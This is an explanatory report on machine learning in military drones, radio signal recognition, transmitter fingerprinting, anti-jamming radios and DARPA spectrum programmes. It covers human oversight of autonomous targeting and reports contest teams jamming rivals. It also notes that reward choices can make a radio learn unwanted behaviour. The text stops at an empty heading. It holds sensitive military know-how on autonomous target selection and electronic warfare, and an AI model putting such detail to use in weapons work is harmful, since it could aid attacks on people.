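# Reliability and Oversight of Learning Systems in Military Autonomy and Communications

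## What learning systems do in weapons and radios

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes at least partly from parameters, which are numbers a computer has fitted to data or experience, rather than entirely from rules that engineers wrote. Armed forces use learning systems to recognise radio signals, choose frequencies, counter jamming, identify targets in camera images and steer vehicles. This report covers radios and vehicles together partly because their methods overlap. A program that sorts radio signals into types, for example, works much like one that sorts pictures of trucks. The other reason is that a person can supervise a distant aircraft or ground vehicle only over a radio link.

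### A Swedish drone

In early 2026, the Swedish company Scaleout published *From Detection to Autonomous Action*, an account of a small drone it had helped test at −18 °C in Karlskoga, Sweden. According to Scaleout, a trained model on the drone's onboard computer searched camera images for a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Each pass over an image produced the vehicle's type, a box around it, a confidence score and the time.

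The remaining steps were conventional engineering. A geometric formula used the box to estimate distance. An object of known width W that spans w pixels in a camera with a focal length of f pixels is about fW/w away. A weighted score then ranked the targets, and a standard feedback controller steered the drone towards the top one. The trained model was one component among several, but its errors could spread to the others. The distance formula relies on the known width of each class of vehicle, so misclassifying a vehicle can also make its estimated distance wrong.

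The drone kept its detections in an onboard database. It sent them live to the ground station and other drones when it had a radio link, and otherwise stored them for later. An adaptive radio would help when the link is jammed, because it could measure the interference and move to a clearer frequency.

Accounts differ on how much people were involved in the flight. Scaleout describes a drone working without connectivity or operator input. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, on a January 2026 demonstration of the same technology, reports that people set the limits and pressed the start button. It also describes a continuous connection and a standby pilot who never stepped in. The difference matters because a pilot with a live link could have stopped the attack.

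### Training, validation and use

A model in this sense is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also named the Department of War since September 2025) estimates that image-recognition models have up to hundreds of millions of them in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Few parameters mean anything on their own, so an engineer cannot find the one for "radar vehicle" and correct it. Developers therefore have to judge the model by its outputs.

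In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached, such as an image labelled "command vehicle" or a stretch of signal labelled with its modulation. The computer runs the examples through the model, measures the gap between output and label as a single number called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the average loss, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss and η is a small step size. After enough steps the model usually labels the training examples well, and if the data are good it may label new ones well too. Gathering the data takes the most effort. A recogniser of enemy drones needs thousands of examples across different light, weather, viewing angles and sensors, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

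Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which nobody can specify the right action at each step. Often, as in chess, the value of a single choice becomes clear only at the end of the task. A program, often inside a simulator, tries a series of actions and receives rewards, numbers that reflect how well it did. Training adjusts a policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation, to raise the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Department of Defense lists vehicle navigation, automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare (detecting, disrupting or protecting the use of radio and radar signals) among the applications. The hard part for the designer is choosing the reward. A radio rewarded only for delivering messages may learn to transmit at full power all the time, which also reveals its position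 to an enemy.

Developers do not judge a model on the examples that trained it. They hold some back as a validation set, which helps them compare versions, and keep a further test set for a last estimate of accuracy. That estimate carries over to the field only so far as the held-back examples resemble what the camera or receiver will meet. Images from one flight on one afternoon resemble each other far more than they resemble next winter's. For this reason the US Army gathers images from a range of environments to train its drone recognition models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. (Weapons testers also speak of validation, but they mean something wider: checking that a whole system serves its intended use.)

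Running a trained system, which engineers call inference, takes less computation than training it because the parameters stay fixed. On the Swedish drone, inference took about 30 milliseconds per image, during which an aircraft flying at 20 metres a second travels 60 centimetres.

### Frozen models and field adaptation

A frozen model's parameters stay fixed during use and change only through an update, as with ordinary software. Field adaptation is learning or retuning while the system operates.

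In the TechRadar interview *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, described how drones use frozen models. A drone that loses its link keeps running its last approved model, and retraining takes place on the ground. Software picks out the images most likely to improve the model, such as those with uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. The ground computer then adjusts the model and tests it against a benchmark. The new version can also run beside the old one in "shadow mode", where its outputs have no effect, before an operator approves it. Hellander said that uncontrolled retraining in the middle of a mission "creates serious assurance problems".

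A test measures one set of parameters under one set of conditions. If the model is frozen, its parameters in the field are the ones the testers examined, and the open question is whether the conditions have changed. If the model keeps learning in the field, its parameters change too, and the test report describes an earlier version of the model. Such a system needs continued testing, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, lists among the main differences from conventional weapons testing.

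Scaleout concedes that a frozen model reflects the conditions of its training, and that snow, camouflage or new kinds of target will degrade its performance. Frequent updates are meant to address this. Under the company's scheme of federated learning, each ground station trains on its own unit's data and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which a central program merges and sends back to every station. If one battalion encounters a new camouflage, its data can then improve every other battalion's recogniser, but if it mislabels what it saw, it can presumably make the others' recognisers worse. Each merged version therefore needs its own testing, including a repeat of the old tests to check that performance has not declined.

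The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart. RBC-Ukraine's *Дроны НАТО обойдут РЭБ*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by Ars Technica, describes a June 2026 trial at an air base in Uppsala in which field computers kept training after they lost contact with the central laboratory, and passed on their new data when the network returned. Training at the front is field adaptation of the wider system. But if a person must approve each new version before a drone runs it, the drone itself still carries a frozen model, and the results of that model's last test still apply.

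### A software-defined radio, from antenna to data

A radio sends data by varying the strength, frequency or phase (position within the cycle) of a wave. The waveform is the full set of rules for doing this, including modulation, coding and timing. Older radios performed each step in a dedicated circuit, so a new waveform could require new hardware. In a software-defined radio, programs do most of the signal processing.

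The antenna turns the passing wave into a very small alternating voltage. An amplifier strengthens it, a filter removes most of what lies outside the wanted band, and in many designs a mixer shifts the signal to a lower frequency that is easier to handle. A converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals, turning the signal into a stream of numbers called samples. To preserve everything in a band of width B, the converter must take at least 2B samples a second, so a band 20 megahertz wide needs at least 40 million.

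Demodulation turns samples into symbols. The program works out where each symbol begins and corrects for the small mismatch between the sender's clock and its own. In one common scheme, quadrature phase-shift keying, each symbol has one of four phases and stands for two bits, and the program picks the phase nearest to the one it measured. Noise makes some of those picks wrong, so the sender adds redundant bits before transmission, which the decoder uses to find and correct errors. The crudest method is to send every bit three times and take a majority vote, but practical codes correct errors much better with less repetition. The decoder then outputs the data, which might be a video frame or an order to turn back.

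Control software runs alongside this chain and sets the frequency, power, modulation and amount of redundancy. Engineers can run a trained model on the raw samples to recognise what kind of transmitter is active, use one in place of the conventional demodulator, or put one in the control software to choose the next frequency. They can also build the radio without one. *Software Defined Radio*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents the flexible radio mainly as a solution to incompatible equipment, which can take months or years to integrate. It describes machine learning as something such radios will be ready to adopt later.

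### Radios that adapt and radios that learn

*Definitions of Software Defined Radio (SDR) and Cognitive Radio System (CRS)* (2009), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, provides standard wording for both terms. In a software-defined radio, software can set or alter operating parameters such as frequency range, modulation type and output power. The definition excludes changes that are part of a radio's normal, predetermined operation, so a mobile phone is not software-defined merely because it adjusts its power as its standard prescribes.

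ITU (2011) defines a cognitive radio as one that obtains knowledge of its surroundings, of established policies and of its own state, adjusts itself accordingly, and learns from the results. Many engineers use the term more loosely, for any radio that senses its surroundings and changes its settings in response, with or without machine learning. The ITU definition is more useful for judging real equipment because it treats obtaining knowledge, adjusting and learning as separate capabilities, and a radio can have the first two without the third.

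An older and more modest term is adaptive radio, which the Wireless Innovation Forum's *SDRF Cognitive Definitions* defines as a radio that monitors its own performance and varies its own parameters to improve it. A written rule is enough for that, such as moving to the next channel on the list if more than one packet in a hundred fails for half a second. A learning radio might instead keep a score for every channel, raise or lower it after each transmission, and favour the channels with high scores. The two could look identical to a user, but they are very different to test. Anyone can read the rule and work out what the radio will do at a given error rate, while the scores depend on everything the radio has encountered so far.

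Speed doesn't show whether a system learns, either. The frequency-hopping drone radios described in Hindustan Times' *Drones don’t just blow up the enemy* change wavelength thousands of times a second, and a conventional hopping radio does this by following a sequence that both ends know in advance. Manufacturers are now building trained models into software-defined radios, as Oncea reports in *The Future Of Software-Defined Radios In Defense And Spectrum Tech*. A label such as "intelligent" or "cognitive" doesn't specify which part of a radio learns or whether it keeps learning after delivery.

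### Automation, autonomy and learning

Automation, autonomy and learning are also easily confused in discussions of weapons. Automation means that a machine carries out a task as its designers specified. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as delegating a task to a machine that can operate without external control, with artificial intelligence as one way to achieve this. Learning differs from both because it concerns where the machine's behaviour came from.

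Some older weapons can find and attack targets using rules that engineers wrote. The Phalanx gun, in service on US warships since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, applying written criteria to radar measurements. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles in search of a target) in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch, as TechRadar notes. It selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, which is the core of the US definition of an autonomous weapon. Finding a radar this way does not require a trained model, because engineers can store the radar's frequency and pulse pattern in a table.

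Learning without autonomy is just as common. For example, a trained model may mark possible targets on a screen for a soldier to accept or dismiss. Learning matters more for testing than people tend to expect. The Department of Defense regards programs built only from human-written rules as "just software" that can be tested with standard methods, whereas trained models can be more sensitive to small changes in input and have more extreme worst cases. Written rules can also be wrong, but an investigator can read them.

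A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each action, while one with a human on the loop acts on its own but lets a person intervene. The standby pilot at the Swedish demonstration was on the loop. Some weapons may have nobody in either position. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts examined Russia's V2U drones and found no communication parts for operator control. That evidence comes from one side in a war, though missing hardware is easier to verify than a claim about software. Even then, people choose where and when to launch. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report, expects that operators will still guide a drone to the right area before it searches alone, because a navigation error on a long solo flight could endanger friendly troops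 or civilians.

### Reliability and oversight

A system is reliable if it works as intended, for a stated time, under stated conditions. For hardware, engineers often assume that faults occur at a constant rate. The chance of running for a time t without a fault is then e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. A radio with an M of 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of running for 100 hours without a fault.

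This arithmetic suits trained models poorly. The Department of Defense points out that software does not wear out. A model's errors depend on what is in front of the sensor, and their timing and size are hard to predict. In the Swedish tests, heavy fog gave the detection models trouble, and counting flying hours would not have predicted that. The "stated conditions" therefore matter most. Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the range of conditions in which a system is meant, and has been shown, to work.

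Accuracy per image is a poor guide to how often a mission will go wrong. At 30 images a second, a recogniser that errs on 1% of images makes 18 errors a minute. If the errors are scattered, averaging over many images removes most of them, and Scaleout's software averages its position estimates in this way. But if a particular camouflage net causes an error in every image, averaging only makes the wrong answer more consistent.

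Oversight is the ability of people to understand a system, approve what it does, stop it and correct it. Pentagon policy similarly calls for staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and for forces to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. People exercise oversight at two points. During a single action, a person in or on the loop may have seconds to judge and needs a working link. Before anyone flies a new version of the model, an engineer or commander approves it and may have days to do so. For oversight of the model, Hellander requires a record of which model ran on each platform, what produced it, where its limits lay and who approved it. Without such a record, an investigator looking into a mistaken strike could not tell whether the fault began with the training images, a later update or the decision to launch.

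## Recognising radio signals with trained models

A military receiver picks up many transmissions not intended for it, including those from enemy radios and radars, mobile phones, and drones. Making sense of them can involve detecting that something is transmitting, classifying the signal's modulation, and identifying the individual transmitter.

### What goes into the model

A software-defined radio usually stores each sample as a pair of numbers, I and Q. Engineers can write any radio signal near a carrier frequency f as I cos(2πft) + Q sin(2πft), where I is the in-phase part and Q the quadrature part. Both change as the sender modulates the wave. Each pair is a point on a plane. Its distance from the centre, √(I² + Q²), gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the phase. A clean quadrature phase-shift keying signal, measured at the middle of each symbol, forms four clusters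 of points, one for each phase.

Many models take these I/Q pairs directly. Others take a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing power. To make one, software cuts the samples into short stretches and calculates how much power each stretch has at each frequency. A frequency-hopping radio appears as scattered short dashes. The spectrogram makes such patterns easy to find, but it normally discards the phase, which some modulations use to carry data.

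How well a trained model recognises radio signals depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers state it in decibels, as 10 log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power). At 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger, and at −20 dB the noise is a hundred times stronger. In open space, doubling the distance to a transmitter lowers the ratio by about 6 dB. A receiver always picks up noise along with the signal, so in *CorteXforge*, Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026) calculated signal power by measuring the total power during a transmission and subtracting the noise power measured when nothing was transmitting.

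### Detecting a transmission

The simplest detector needs no training. It averages I² + Q² over a short window, which gives the received power, and reports a transmission when the average exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches weaker signals but produces more false alarms, because noise exceeds it by chance more often. A detector with a threshold that suits open country may trigger constantly in a city.

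A trained detector often works on a spectrogram, much as an image model works on a photograph. The network responds to shapes such as the sharp start of a burst. It outputs a box around each suspected transmission, showing its start and end times and its lowest and highest frequencies, along with a confidence score. With enough examples, the network may learn to ignore the signal from a familiar radio mast and mark the weak drone link beside it. Someone still has to choose the score above which a detection counts, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more signals.

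### Classifying the modulation

A signal's modulation is a clue to what kind of equipment is transmitting, and a receiver needs this information to recover the data. Engineers traditionally worked out statistics that differ between modulations. For example, raising a sample to the fourth power multiplies its phase by four. The four phases of quadrature phase-shift keying are 90° apart, so they all land on the same angle and their average is large. With eight phases, 45° apart, half the results point in the opposite direction to the other half, so the average is close to zero.

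A convolutional neural network learns from examples which patterns to detect in a signal. Its filters are short rows of weights. The computer slides each filter along the samples, multiplying and adding at every position, and gets a large number wherever the samples resemble the pattern in the weights. Later layers detect patterns among those results, and the last layer produces one score for each modulation type. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which add up to 1.

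In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) trained a convolutional network to recognise 11 modulation types. They simulated the signals, including fading and clock drift, cut them into windows of 128 I/Q pairs, and varied the signal-to-noise ratio from −20 to +20 dB. In heavy noise, the network could work with signals 2.5 to 5 dB weaker than classifiers built on hand-designed statistics needed for the same accuracy. A gain of 3 dB doubles the area a receiver can cover in open space. Above +5 dB, the two approaches performed about equally.

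At +18 dB the network made few errors, and most of those had an obvious cause. For instance, it sometimes misclassified broadcast FM as AM because the voice recordings contained silences in which only the carrier remained. At −6 dB, the network and the methods it was compared with were about 50% accurate, give or take 20 points. The paper's figure of 87.4% accuracy across all noise levels is hard to reconcile with this. About a third of the test signals were at −6 dB or below, and if the network classified half of those and all the others correctly, its overall accuracy would still be little more than 80%.

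The follow-up, *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017; journal version 2018), used 24 modulation types, windows of 1,024 I/Q pairs and signal strengths from −20 to +30 dB (the energy of each symbol relative to the noise). A deeper network trained on a million simulated examples reached about 95% accuracy on strong signals. Accuracy passed 80% for every type by about 10 dB, but it never reached 100% for the densest modulations, which pack up to 256 points into the I/Q plane. With fewer than about 4,000 training examples the network did little better than guessing, and it kept improving until about a million.

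The same team then sent 1.44 million signals between two software-defined radios in a laboratory. A network trained on part of these recordings correctly identified 95.6% of the rest at about 10 dB. Networks trained only on simulated signals identified between 64% and 80% of the recordings, and retraining their last layers on real signals raised their accuracy by about ten percentage points. The conditions were easy because the radios had very stable clocks and stood almost next to each other.

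Much recent work, including *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) and *HFEMCNet* (2026), still uses the datasets from these two studies. *HFEMCNet* describes the 2018 dataset as including over-the-air recordings, but Joly and colleagues class it as entirely synthetic. *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR* (2025) combines that dataset with new signals, some sent over the air and others only looped back inside the computer. A high score on such data is weak evidence of how well a classifier would perform on signals received in the field.

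Joly and colleagues, with funding from France's Defence Innovation Agency, trained a network that averaged 61.4% accuracy on the 2018 dataset across all noise levels, and more than 90% on strong signals. They then recorded nearly three million examples of the same 24 modulations, using four software-defined radios in a shielded room. Without retraining, the network was 23.2% accurate on these recordings, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Noise alone can't explain the drop, because accuracy did not clearly improve as the signals got stronger.

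Simulation was still useful for initial training. After further training on real recordings, the network did at least as well as one trained on those recordings alone, and its advantage was greatest when recordings were few. But the shielded room kept out nearly all outside interference and nothing in it moved, so the results don't show how well either network would perform outdoors.

### Identifying an individual transmitter

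Two radios of the same model never transmit in exactly the same way, and radio fingerprinting uses the differences to tell which device sent a signal. *Exposing the Fingerprint* lists the small hardware faults that cause these differences, including errors in carrier frequency, irregular sampling and an imbalance between the I and Q circuits. For instance, an oscillator that runs two parts per million fast raises a 2.4-gigahertz carrier by 4.8 kilohertz, which shifts the phase by about 110° in 64 microseconds.

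Fingerprints are useful because they are harder to copy than addresses. Microwaves & RF's *Algorithms to Antenna* gives the example of an impostor that transmits the address of a genuine Wi-Fi router. The address matches the receiver's records but the fingerprint does not, so the receiver can report an impersonator. A military receiver could use the same method to follow one enemy radio from place to place, even if its operators changed its call sign.

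A fingerprinting network takes I/Q samples and outputs a probability for each device on its list. In *Chameleons' Oblivion*, Agadakos and colleagues built one that treats each I/Q pair as a single complex number. Multiplying that number by a complex weight scales and rotates it, which preserves the relation between I and Q that a network handling them separately could lose. A recurrent layer then processes the samples in order, carrying information forward from earlier ones.

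The team tested its networks in an evaluation by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, using datasets of up to 1,000 devices with 100 to 800 short training signals from each. Given 64 microseconds of signal, the network identified the correct device 72% of the time for Wi-Fi and 100% for ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their identity and position. An accuracy of 72% may be enough to narrow a search but would be a poor basis for attacking a particular transmitter.

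A network can also score highly by relying on the wrong evidence. *Learning RF signatures with complex CNNs* (Madhow, 2020) warns that networks "cheat whenever they can". If each training device stayed in one spot, the network may learn the echoes of that spot. It may also read an address in the message, or rely on a frequency error that will drift as the oscillator warms up. One precaution is to make the devices as alike as possible. *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (2019) describes a dataset of 19 identical devices with the same firmware, address and transmitted data. This removes some of the shortcuts, but not the effects of position. Researchers have studied deliberate imitation less than changes of time and place, according to *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (Cao, Adhikari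 and colleagues, 2025).

### DARPA's radio learning programme

DARPA set out to build a general foundation for this work in its Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme, which it announced in 2017. The now archived page DARPA's *RFMLS* lists four tasks:

- Fingerprinting: recognise a transmitter from its hardware imperfections.
- Fingerprint enhancement: have a radio adjust its own waveform so that friendly receivers can recognise it more easily.
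- Spectrum awareness: pick out the important signals in a wide band.
- Autonomous configuration: tune the receiver's hardware to find as many important signals as possible.

BAE Systems announced in *DARPA contract to apply machine learning to the radio frequency spectrum* (2018) that it had won a $9.2 million contract for the first phase of the programme. Its lead investigator told Defense Daily that the work would run in three phases. Seapower reported that a second contract, worth up to $4.7 million, paid the company to supply hardware on which other teams could run their algorithms. Northeastern University released fingerprinting code from its contract in a public repository, *RFMLS NEU*. The programme also helped to fund Madhow's research in California.

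Expedition Technology, a Virginia company, was the prime contractor for a detector that learned to find and classify important or unusual signals across a wide band. The company says, in an announcement published by Intelligence Community News, that the US Navy then hired it to turn the prototype into a product for ships. The contract shows that the Navy saw promise in the detector, but not that it works at sea. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

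The fullest public assessment of the programme is a short conference summary by a DARPA manager, Davies (2022), in *Accelerating RF Autonomy for Uncertain Environments*. He credits the programme with extracting more informative features from signals and speeding up the development of detectors, but again gives no accuracy figures. The programme relied on supervised learning from labelled data, which he considers less suitable where designers can't specify the environment in advance, as is the case on most battlefields.

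### Signals that are not on the list

DARPA's original ambition was wider. It expected that a system with rich enough training data could identify "both known and previously unseen" waveforms (DARPA, 2017). A standard classifier can't identify unseen waveforms because it has to choose from a fixed list of signal types. The network in *Drone classification from RF fingerprints using deep residual nets* (2020), for example, has ten outputs and divides its probability among them even when an eleventh kind of signal arrives.

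A network's confidence gives little protection against misclassifying unfamiliar signals. Suppose a network with three classes gives a familiar signal scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns the highest score into a probability of about 94%. Now suppose an unfamiliar signal matches every class badly and scores −6, −9 and −10. The highest probability is again about 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An operator who sees only the percentage can't tell whether the signal matches one class well or all three badly.

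Designers can add an "unknown" class and train it on miscellaneous signals, as the Microwaves & RF tutorial does with unlisted routers. This works best when later unknowns resemble the miscellaneous examples. Designers can also measure how far a new signal lies from all the training examples and reject it beyond some distance. Or they can combine the network with classifiers that use hand-designed features, as *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023) does. All of these methods need a threshold. If it is too strict, the system rejects known transmitters when conditions are noisy, and if it is too loose, the system mistakes new transmitters for known ones. To test the threshold fairly, developers have to keep whole types of transmitter out of the training data, rather than just some recordings of each type.

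Companies that sell drone detectors have a strong incentive to claim they have solved this problem. In July 2026 DroneShield released a detection engine that, according to its *RfAI-3*, finds uncatalogued drones and leaves adversaries "no exploitable gap". Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection* explains that the engine first detects whatever is transmitting, then compares it with known drone signatures. If nothing matches, the engine creates a new signature and shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment.

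That design is plausible, since a receiver can detect a transmission without knowing its type. Deciding that an unfamiliar transmission comes from a drone is much harder, and DroneShield's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it. The company points out that Ukraine's defence ministry approved 413 new uncrewed systems in the first half of 2026. This is a fair reason to doubt fixed catalogues, but a new airframe may carry an old radio, so the number of new signals could be much smaller. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable have no radio control link, which leaves much less for a receiver to detect, and DroneShield concedes that they are a challenge.

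### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a receiver picks up 10,000 emissions, of which 10 are hostile, and the detector flags 99% of the hostile emissions and 1% of the others. It will flag about 10 hostile emissions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct.

In general, if b is the share of emissions that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is db / (db + f(1 − b)). When hostile emissions are rare, f matters far more than d. Raising the detection rate in the example from 99% to 100% barely changes the result, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% makes about half the alarms correct.

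The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the receiver is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 emissions were hostile, as they might be near a front line, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A buyer can't assume that a detector that does well there will do as well at an airport, where hostile emissions are probably rarer.

A second sensor can help reduce false alarms. If a radar with the same error rates checked every alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the receiver's, one false alarm and nearly ten true ones would remain. But the two sensors' mistakes are often related. Both may flag a hobbyist's drone, for instance, because it transmits like a drone and looks like one on radar. Someone still has to find out whose drone it is before choosing a response.

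## Radios and jammers that choose their own settings

Once a radio's receiver has identified the signals present, the radio might move to a clearer channel, raise its power or switch to a slower waveform that survives more interference. A jammer has to choose which signal to disrupt, on what frequency and with what kind of interference. Engineers can write rules for these choices, train a model to make them, or combine the two.

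### Sensing, choosing, observing and updating

A radio that chooses its own settings repeats four steps. First, it measures the power on each channel and counts how many recent packets failed. Second, it chooses a setting and transmits. Third, it observes the result, usually through acknowledgements, the short replies a receiver sends when a packet arrives intact. Fourth, it updates the information it will use for the next choice. A radio that follows written rules updates only its measurements, while one that learns also updates its scores for the settings.

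The best setting depends on what the users need. The most data a channel can carry without error is B log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second, where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number. A 1-megahertz channel with a ratio of 15 can carry up to 4 million bits a second. If a jammer raises the noise until the ratio is 1, the limit falls to 1 million bits a second. The radio could stay on the channel and send a quarter as much data, which is plenty for voice but perhaps too little for video. It could restore the old rate with 15 times the power, but that would make it much easier to locate. Or it could move to another channel, but the receiver would have to move too, and the instruction to do so may have to travel over the jammed link.

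### Learning what a channel is worth

Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every action, the program applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

For a radio, the state is the information it has when it chooses a setting, such as the interference on each channel and the channel it used last. The action is the setting it chooses. The reward r might be 1 for an acknowledged packet and 0 for a lost one, perhaps minus a small penalty for power use. The new state is s′, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count. The bracket measures how far the outcome differed from the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the radio adds to the estimate.

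When γ is zero, the radio does not look ahead, and each value is a running average of past rewards, weighted toward recent ones. Suppose channel A has a value of 0.9, channel B has 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. If a jammer blocks A, each transmission there earns a reward of 0, which multiplies A's value by 0.9. The value falls to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48, so the radio loses six packets before B has the higher value.

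At a learning rate of 0.5, one failure would cut A's value to 0.45 and the radio would leave at once. Even with no jammer, if A lost one packet in ten, the radio would abandon a good channel at the first lost packet. Over a long run on such a channel, the value fluctuates around 0.9 with a standard deviation of √(0.09α/(2 − α)), which is about 0.07 at the lower rate and 0.17 at the higher one. Designers have to trade a quick response to jamming against a tendency to react to random losses.

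After the radio leaves channel A, A's value stays at 0.48, because the radio updates only the channels it uses. If the jammer stops, the radio won't detect the change unless it sometimes tries a channel that has a lower value, and each trial may lose a packet. Listening before sending helps, but a channel that is quiet at the sender may still be jammed at the receiver.

A table of values also quickly grows too large to manage. Ten channels that are each clear or busy make 1,024 states, and forty make more than a trillion. Designers can merge similar states or use deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the values from the measurements.

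The method suits radars as well as radios. Defence Blog's *New machine learning approach promises breakthrough performance for military radars* relays a US Army announcement of work with Virginia Tech on radars that share frequencies with 4G and 5G networks. The software learns how the interference changes, finds clear spectrum and fits the radar's waveform into it. A narrower signal makes nearby objects harder to tell apart, because a radar can separate two objects in range only if they are at least c/2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the signal's bandwidth. Narrowing the signal from 100 to 20 megahertz raises that distance from 1.5 to 7.5 metres, so a reward that counted only avoided interference would produce a radar that avoids interference but separates objects poorly. The Army's forecast of "unprecedented spectrum dominance" is a hope for future versions, not a test result.

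### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

From 2016 to 2019, DARPA ran a public contest to test whether radio networks could share spectrum without a human-made frequency plan. RCR Wireless' *Five things to know about DARPA's spectrum grand challenge* reported 30 teams near the start, 24 of them self-funded. Nineteen qualified for the first preliminary event and 15 competed in the second, which raised the number of radios in a match from 15 to 50, according to DARPA (2019). Ten teams reached the final.

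The matches took place in Colosseum, a test bed that Bonati, Johari and colleagues (2021), in *Colosseum*, describe in detail. It has 128 nodes, each with a server and a software-defined radio. Another 128 radios connect the nodes to a bank of programmable chips that imitates the space between them, so nothing travels through open air. If xᵢ is the signal from node i, node j receives

yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ ∗ hᵢⱼ

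where hᵢⱼ describes the path from i to j. The operation ∗, called convolution, adds together delayed and weakened copies of the signal, much as echoes off buildings would. Because every node receives the sum of all the transmissions, the radios really do interfere with each other. DARPA could also repeat a match under identical radio conditions, which nobody can do outdoors. The imitation has limits, though. Each path has room for 512 delays but uses only four, to save computation and storage, and a scenario covers at most one square kilometre.

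In a standard late-stage match, five teams ran ten radios each. One scenario, Alleys of Austin, imitated squads of soldiers moving through a city with a drone above each squad. Others covered a wildfire, a shopping mall and a steadily shrinking frequency band. The networks had to deliver voice calls, video and files, and a team earned points for each data stream only after the stream had met the required speed and delay for several seconds in a row. The teams could share their positions, the frequencies they were using and their estimated scores over a separate low-rate channel.

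The scoring rule was meant to make the teams cooperate. If every team earned at least a threshold number of points in a given second, each kept its own points. Otherwise, every team received the lowest team's score. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams earn 80, 70, 60, 55 and 40. All five receive 40. If the leader gives up a little spectrum, so that its points drop to 78 and the weakest team's rise to 50, the leader's score rises from 40 to 78. One competitor's paper, *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), concludes that no team could win simply by being greedy.

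That was true of the early rounds of the final, but less so of the last one. The third-placed team, Zylinium, explains why in Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020). The early rounds added up match scores and eliminated the weakest team, so lowering everyone's scores was dangerous. In the last round, the five remaining teams were judged by their rank in each match. A team that jammed all the others risked nothing worse than a draw, while a team that didn't could finish last. Zylinium noticed late how aggressive its rivals had become, and wrote that its carefully built design did not suit the contest that was developing.

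### What the radios achieved

The clearest comparison with fixed allocation came in December 2018. *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) reports that each candidate team first operated in its own 5 megahertz alongside four other teams, and its performance there became its baseline. DARPA then removed the boundaries. A team had five attempts to beat its own baseline while the other four also beat theirs. Six teams succeeded, according to DARPA (2018), and four more passed soon afterwards.

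Ten of the 15 teams showed that sharing spectrum could beat a fixed plan in at least one scenario. A fixed plan is easy to beat when demand varies, because a network with little to send leaves its share idle. Passing once in five attempts is also a much lower standard than a military network would need. IEEE Spectrum's *With DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Completed, What's the Next Step* reported that in some matches of the final, the five teams together sent "over 200 or 300 percent more data" than rigid allocations allow. That figure comes from the best matches, and the article gives no average. The magazine also stressed that the radios were not ready for the market.

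GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the final in Los Angeles on 23 October 2019 and took the $2 million prize. It beat Vanderbilt University's MarmotE by one point, in what DARPA (2019) called "a battle right until the end". A MarmotE member recalls in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019) that GatorWings was nearly eliminated in the shrinking-band round. With margins this small, the ranking is weak evidence of which design was best.

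### How much the winners' radios had learned

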